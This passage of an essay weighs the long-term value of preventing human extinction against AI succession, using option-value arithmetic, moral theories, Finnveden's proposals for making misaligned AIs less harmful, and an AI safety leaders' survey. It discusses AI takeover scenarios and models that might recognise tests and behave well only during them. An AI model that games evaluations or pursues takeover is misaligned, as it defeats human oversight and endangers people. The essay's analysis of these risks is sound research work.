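For an optimist, a replacement can be good, neutral or bad, so the adjustment can go either way and is often small. A pessimist thinks that a civilization with human values would do more harm than good, and that one that cares even less about our concerns would have a worse ratio of harm to good. With such a replacement, extinction no longer leaves a peaceful, empty universe. With *r* = ½, someone who gives the two outlooks equal weight would value preventing extinction at 0 before the adjustment and at (43 − 25)/2 = 9 after it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also conclude, from their own rough estimates, that people who are torn about the future should become more favourable to preventing extinction.

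One explicit assumption is that optimists and pessimists would rank the same set of possible futures in the same order. The two groups may disagree about how good a human future is, but they have to agree that an alien one is usually worse. Some readers of an early draft thought their reflected preferences didn't depend on anything human, and they might set *r* close to 1. Someone whose values are opposed to most people's could set it above 1. In the pessimist's example, the replacement becomes neutral at *r* = 3, and above that extinction has positive value.

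The average for *r* may also hide differences between replacements. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans and so be less likely to lose control of an AI, but they don't give such specific arguments much weight. They also say that the formula is very uncharitable to efforts to prevent extinction, because it leaves out other benefits, such as a lower risk of disasters that would set civilization back without ending it.

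When a misaligned AI causes the extinction, the replacement is already present, so *p* could be close to 1. With *r* = ⅓ and *a* = 0.7, the AI's civilization is worth −56 to the pessimist, compared with −50 for the human one. Preventing the AI from replacing us is worth +6, whereas preventing extinction by a pandemic was worth −22. A pessimist could therefore support AI alignment work while being unenthusiastic about preventing pandemics.

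This reversal depends heavily on *a*. An AI that filled space with unfeeling machines might create very little that mattered to us. If *a* were 0.1, the pessimist would value its civilization at only −8, which is 42 points better than the human future. That would still be worse than an empty universe, but whether pessimists should fear an AI civilization more than human expansion depends on how many minds it would create and whether those minds could suffer.

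## How the three outcomes compare

Two people who agree on every forecast about a misaligned AI can still disagree about whether its civilization would be better than an empty universe, because their moral views differ. Let H be the value of human survival, S the value of AI succession and E the value of total extinction. What later agents learn and do can change the order of H, S and E on some moral views, but makes little or no difference on others.

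### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in 2025 about extinction by superintelligence, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. They disagree about Being Extinct, and Torres sorts moral views on it into three positions.

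On equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. If a superintelligence killed 8 billion people, that would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more. But if it persuaded everyone with good arguments to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would necessarily have happened. Torres holds a version of this view and adds that a catastrophe that ends humanity could cause extra suffering, because its victims would know that nobody would live after them.

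On further-loss views, the absence of humans is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought killing the last 1% would make a much bigger difference than killing the first 99%, because it would also prevent any later generations from existing. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could live over the next 10 million years, about 60,000 times the number alive today.

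Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than human survival, though most of them reject killing. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence always harms a person, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

Torres applies these positions to AI and treats the superintelligence as having no moral worth of its own, which makes succession nearly equivalent to total extinction. This leaves out what the superintelligence does next. As an option holder, it could create minds that live well or badly, so S could be far above or far below E. Parfit's comparison also changes if an AI civilization continues after the last person dies, because the loss from killing the last 1% is then H − S instead of H − E.

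### Four moral views and their rankings

Bostrom (2003) argued that total utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because the probability that the universe is eventually colonized matters most to them. An AI civilization would probably colonize it too, so this argument alone doesn't show that human survival is better than succession.

*Eigenism* (2026) warns that utilitarian reasoning could imply that we should replace ourselves. Humans are fragile and take many resources to support, and the same resources could support many more contented digital minds. For example, 10 billion people with a well-being of 10 each have a total of 100 billion, while a trillion digital minds with a well-being of 0.2 each have a total of 200 billion, although every one of them is barely happy. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* instead gives the most moral weight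 to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community, which interchangeable AI agents would not.

But people who control the future can create digital minds too. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. The utilitarian ranking therefore depends on whether humans or AIs would use the same resources better, and utilitarians who accept Barnett's case for unaligned AI may not rank human control first. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), support for succession is also growing outside philosophy.

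Option value can change any part of the utilitarian ranking. Suppose that, if nobody changed course, a human future would be worth 10 and an AI future 20, because AIs would grow faster. If humans learned enough to add 40 and the AIs added nothing, the human future would be worth 50 and would rank above the AI future.

Suffering-focused views differ in how much happiness can make up for suffering. If happiness can make up for some suffering, a civilization that learns to prevent its worst failures may go from being worse than E to being better. On the strictest views, nothing can make up for intense suffering, so the best a civilization can do within its own borders is to cause none, which is only as good as an empty universe. On these views, the option to stop can bring H or S closer to E but can't make either better than E.

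There is an exception if survivors could prevent suffering that would continue after extinction. Eduard von Hartmann, a 19th-century German pessimist, thought existence was full of suffering but still wanted civilization to continue, because he hoped later people would discover how to end all life in the universe. This is an option value argument, though most people would find its aim horrifying.

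Person-affecting views focus on the interests of people who already exist. If a takeover and a pandemic would each kill everyone alive in the same week, S and E are equal on these views, and nothing the AI learned later could make one better than the other. These views rank human survival first, but they can still support taking a large risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

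Keeping the decision open does a lot of harm on this view, because about 170,000 people die every day. If waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and nearly pointless if it improves very slowly. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work, although most of the option value of survival concerns them. On a strict person-affecting view, the torture of any number of people who don't exist yet also wouldn't matter, which critics find very hard to believe.

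On species-preserving views, H ranks first and S and E usually tie, since neither contains any humans. The reason for wanting humans to survive can break the tie, though. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and his examples include singing, family celebrations and jokes. An AI civilization might have none of these. But someone who mainly regrets that humanity would never complete its scientific theory of the universe could be glad that AI might finish it.

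| Moral view | Usual ranking | Can option value change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utilitarian | Depends on how much well-being each future would contain | Yes, at every position |
| Suffering-focused, but happiness also counts | E often above S, with H uncertain | Yes |
| Suffering-focused, and only suffering counts | E first | Only if survivors could prevent suffering that E would leave |
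| Person-affecting | H first, S and E tied if the same people die | Not between S and E |
| Species-preserving | H first, S and E usually tied | Only if the AI would bring humans back |

### What we gain by preventing each disaster

If people prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, they don't thereby secure a human future, because AI could still replace them later. Let *q* be the chance that it does, provided people avoid all other extinctions. Preventing a non-AI extinction then gains

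(1 − *q*)H + *q*S − E.

Turning a succession into human survival gains

H − S.

Suppose H = 100, E = 0 and *q* = 0.3. If S is −50, preventing the pandemic gains 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) − 0 = 55, and preventing the succession gains 100 − (−50) = 150.

| Value of AI succession (S) | Gain from preventing a non-AI extinction | Gain from turning a succession into human survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 76 | 80 |
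| 0 | 70 | 100 |
| −50 | 55 | 150 |
| −250 | −5 | 350 |

Each one-point drop in the successor's value lowers the value of preventing a pandemic by 0.3 points and raises the value of preventing the succession by one point. If the successor is worth 20, the two gains are almost equal. If it is worth about −233, humanity surviving a pandemic is on average no better than an empty universe, because the 30% chance of a terrible successor offsets the 70% chance of a good human future.

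The formulas also work for option value alone. In the earlier example, where the future was equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, having somebody decide as we would was worth 50, so H = 50 and E = 0. If the successor would also decide as we would, S is 50, so preventing a pandemic gains 50 and preventing the succession gains nothing. If the successor can't or won't change course, S is 0, so preventing a pandemic gains 35 and preventing the succession gains 50. If it chooses the opposite of what we would want, S is −50 and the gains are 20 and 100 respectively.

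People who survive a pandemic keep the option to shape the future only if they also keep control. The more harm a misaligned AI would do with that option after replacing humanity, the less it helps to protect humanity only from other threats.

A gain of −5 from preventing a pandemic is no reason to welcome one, because the figure leaves out the deaths of 8 billion people, which is terrible on almost every moral view. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says that its criticism is a reason to put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, not a reason to consider raising the risk of extinction. If progress on AI cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.2, preventing the pandemic would gain 80 − 50 = 30, even with a successor worth −250.

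The first formula assumes that a pandemic would leave no successor to humanity. Once AI systems can maintain their own power stations and factories, they might keep running after a pandemic kills every human. If their civilization would also be worth S, preventing the pandemic gains (1 − *q*)(H − S), which is 245 when S is −250. In that case, preventing the pandemic is more valuable the worse the successor would be.

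A *q* of 0.3 may be too high if succession requires every human to die. One AI safety researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone gives a *q* of about 0.09. At that *q*, preventing a pandemic would still gain 68.5 if the successor were worth −250. But people who survived a takeover might own and decide almost nothing, so 0.3 could be more accurate for option value.

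E also need not be 0, because aliens or a later species might use what we left behind. If their civilization would be worth 10 on average, preventing a pandemic gains 10 less than it would if E were 0, but the gain from turning a succession into human survival stays the same.

### Four ways to improve the future

During the EA Forum's debate week, MacAskill listed four kinds of work: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Each changes one quantity in the formulas. The table shows the gains with *q* = 0.3, ignoring the chance that some other extinction happens anyway.

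| Kind of work | Example of progress | Gain if S = −50 | Gain if S = −250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A future at all | Chance of total extinction falls by 1 percentage point | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| More human futures | *q* falls by 1 percentage point | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Better human futures | H rises by 1 point | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Better AI futures | S rises by 1 point | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The table shows that improving a very bad successor could be worth a lot. Raising S from −250 to −50, which makes the AI merely bad instead of horrible, is worth 0.3 × 200 = 60. That is more than half of the 0.3 × 350 = 105 that would be gained by eliminating the risk of succession. The table doesn't show which work is best, because raising H by a point may take a very different amount of effort from reducing the risk by a percentage point.

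It might also be easier to find useful work that nobody is doing. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill argued that people already have strong reasons of their own to prevent extinction. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American should be worth more than $1 trillion to the country. (Two participants doubted that a figure used for ordinary safety spending is much use for thinking about extinction.) By contrast, hardly anyone is interested in whether a misaligned AI that kills us all would then produce a slightly better future.

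Mogensen worried that the effects of work on values and institutions would fade. Extinction is permanent, but a change in society's values may disappear within a century unless something locks it in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

Their disagreement matters less for work on the values of a future ruling AI, because a takeover could itself lock those values in. A value that survived training and made the AI a little kinder might then last for millions of years, though the hard part is getting it to survive until the takeover.

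### When large-scale suffering is easier to prevent

Some people argue from option value that preventing extinction should take priority over reducing s-risks. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks, objects that humanity can lose its options without dying out. This could happen if AI takes control and then causes enormous suffering, or if humans settle distant stars so early that they can't coordinate afterwards. DiGiovanni concludes that option value need not favour work on extinction risk from AI if preventing s-risks is easier than ensuring that AIs don't want to disempower humans at all, or if the person choosing is much better at work on s-risks.

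Suppose that 90% of successors are worth 0 and 10% are worth −2,500, for an average of −250. If the chance of succession, *q*, is 0.3, reducing it by 1 percentage point gains 3.5. If researchers instead reduced the share of horrible successors from 10% to 8%, the average would rise to −200 and the gain would be 15. They would have to cut the chance of succession by more than 4 percentage points to do as much good.

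The case is weaker if horrible successors are less likely. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of this work for anyone who expects the future to be very good. But few people work on s-risks, and avoiding one kind of disaster may be easier than aligning an AI completely.

Moral uncertainty also gives some support to work on s-risks. Utilitarians, pessimists and people who want to preserve the human species disagree about what makes a future good, but most of them would want to prevent astronomical suffering.

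### Making AI-controlled futures less bad

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Finnveden considers what people should do if they can't align AI and can't coordinate to avoid building it. They might still be able to influence which misaligned AI they get.

One of Finnveden's proposals is to make AIs less spiteful. A spiteful AI wants to frustrate other agents, even when it gains nothing else by doing so. He cites human sadism as evidence that such desires can arise naturally, and suggests that training an AI only on zero-sum games could encourage them. A paperclip maximizer without spite would still be indifferent to us, but it would have one less reason to make threats or carry them out.

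Another is to give AIs diminishing returns to resources, so that each additional galaxy matters less to them than the last. Suppose an AI values a small guaranteed payment at 80 and the whole universe at 100. If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding and failure is worth 0, the AI expects 50 from trying, so it does better to accept the payment. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with MacAskill compares this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have too much to lose. If this approach worked, it would reduce *q* as well as improve S. An AI almost certain to win would still expect more from a takeover.

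Finnveden also discusses surrogate goals, which an AI adopts so that anyone threatening it will target them instead of what it originally cared about. These goals hardly affect the AI's ordinary behaviour. For example, an AI that cares about suffering might also come to care about preserving some worthless object. A rival could then threaten to destroy the object rather than to torture minds. This would protect us only if the rival believed that the AI really cared about the object and would keep caring.

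Finnveden would also like AIs to care a little about humans, enough to leave them a small utopia in the solar system. If value grows in proportion to resources, this utopia would add very little. But MacAskill describes a happy and peaceful civilization that stays in the solar system for five billion years. He finds it very hard to believe that this civilization would have less than one part in 10²² of all possible value, even though humanity could reach about 10²² stars. Someone who shares that intuition could regard a takeover that left humans such a civilization as much closer in value to human survival than to extinction.

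Finnveden wants researchers to study how training shapes an AI's personality, so that developers can give AIs these traits. Researchers could vary the training data and method, then test the AI in situations unlike those it trained on. It might be very hard to train an AI to accept human correction but fairly easy to train it not to be spiteful, so research that failed to align AI could still make it less dangerous. As a last resort, developers could train several models, test each for the traits they want and deploy the best. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

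He is more sceptical of trying to give a misaligned AI most of our values. Human values are complicated, and a method that could instil them would probably also let developers make the AI safe. He expects all these backup plans to be much worse than successful alignment.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests training AIs that are uncertain about ethics and want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Such an AI might notice its own moral mistakes, as might any successor that treats its values as open to correction.

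MacAskill doubts that companies will build an AI that follows its own conclusions about ethics. They want models that are predictable and avoid controversy, and they have little reason to plan for losing control. Such an AI may also be harder to correct, so building it to improve S could raise *q*. Suppose S rises from −50 to −20 but *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The average value of the future then falls from 55 to 60 − 8 = 52, even though the successor is better.

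### What AI safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

They also rated, from −2 to +2, whether the field should put less or more effort into various problems. Takeover by *humans* using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average of the categories the organisers highlighted, at +0.78. Work on better futures averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, mainly because people who expected AI capable of most jobs to arrive later wanted to move effort elsewhere.

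Preventing a human dictatorship raises H in the formulas. Surviving a pandemic would be worth much less under a dictator who never reconsidered. So the respondents may be right to want more work on preventing dictatorship even if misaligned AI is the larger risk, since they were asked about changing the current balance of effort, not about which problem matters most.

The survey is weak evidence about what anyone should do. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people who already shared certain views, and that widely read memos for the event had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also thought the question was confusing, because some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others asked for more of everything.

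The 25% estimate combines extinction with disempowerment, so it is not an estimate of *q* either. Respondents also disagreed about what counted. One said that it would not count as disempowerment if reflected human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like us were around. Another put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

### Acting on uncertain guesses

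Nobody has measured S, and the numbers above are mostly invented. A critic could reasonably say that the real ones depend on so many unknown events that we have no idea which actions help. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. These judgements are also unsettled. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* offers the guess that influencing uncontrolled AI matters less than keeping AI under human control, but says this guess has historically been "very unstable".

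DiGiovanni discusses a partial answer. If people can tell that one kind of lock-in is more likely than another to lead to massive suffering, they only need to predict whether an action makes that kind of lock-in more or less likely in the near term, not everything that happens over the next million years. DiGiovanni admits that it could still be very hard to tell which kinds are more dangerous.

Some conclusions also hold even if the guesses are far off. Replacing a succession with human survival gained between 80 and 350 in the examples, so someone who thought all four values of S equally likely would expect to gain 170. The gain would be negative only if the successor's future were better than ours. Total utilitarians who agree with Barnett have to take that possibility seriously, but for most other people it would require an unusually good successor or an unusually bad human future.

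The value of preventing other extinctions is less certain, because it may depend on a small chance of an extreme outcome. If 2% of successors are worth −12,500 and the rest are worth 0, S is −250 and preventing a pandemic is worth −5. If only 0.2% are that bad, S is −25 and preventing a pandemic is worth 62.5. Nobody can tell a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance here. A person with a strictly suffering-focused view may therefore be unable to say whether preventing a pandemic is good for the long-term future, though they would be sure that making horrible successors rarer is.

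Research into a kind of work can be worthwhile even when nobody knows whether that work would succeed. MacAskill argued in Tremlett's symposium that when few people have explored a problem, we should give real weight to the chance that progress on it is fairly easy, which justifies at least enough work to find out. Ten years earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could do useful work on AI takeover, but dozens of organisations now do. That is one favourable example, and MacAskill warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that many of his own suggestions may be misguided or harmful.

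Uncertainty is also a reason to make decisions that expire. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions, including any rules about AI rights or the ownership of space, should end after a set time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years so that each generation could make its own. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project led by the United States.
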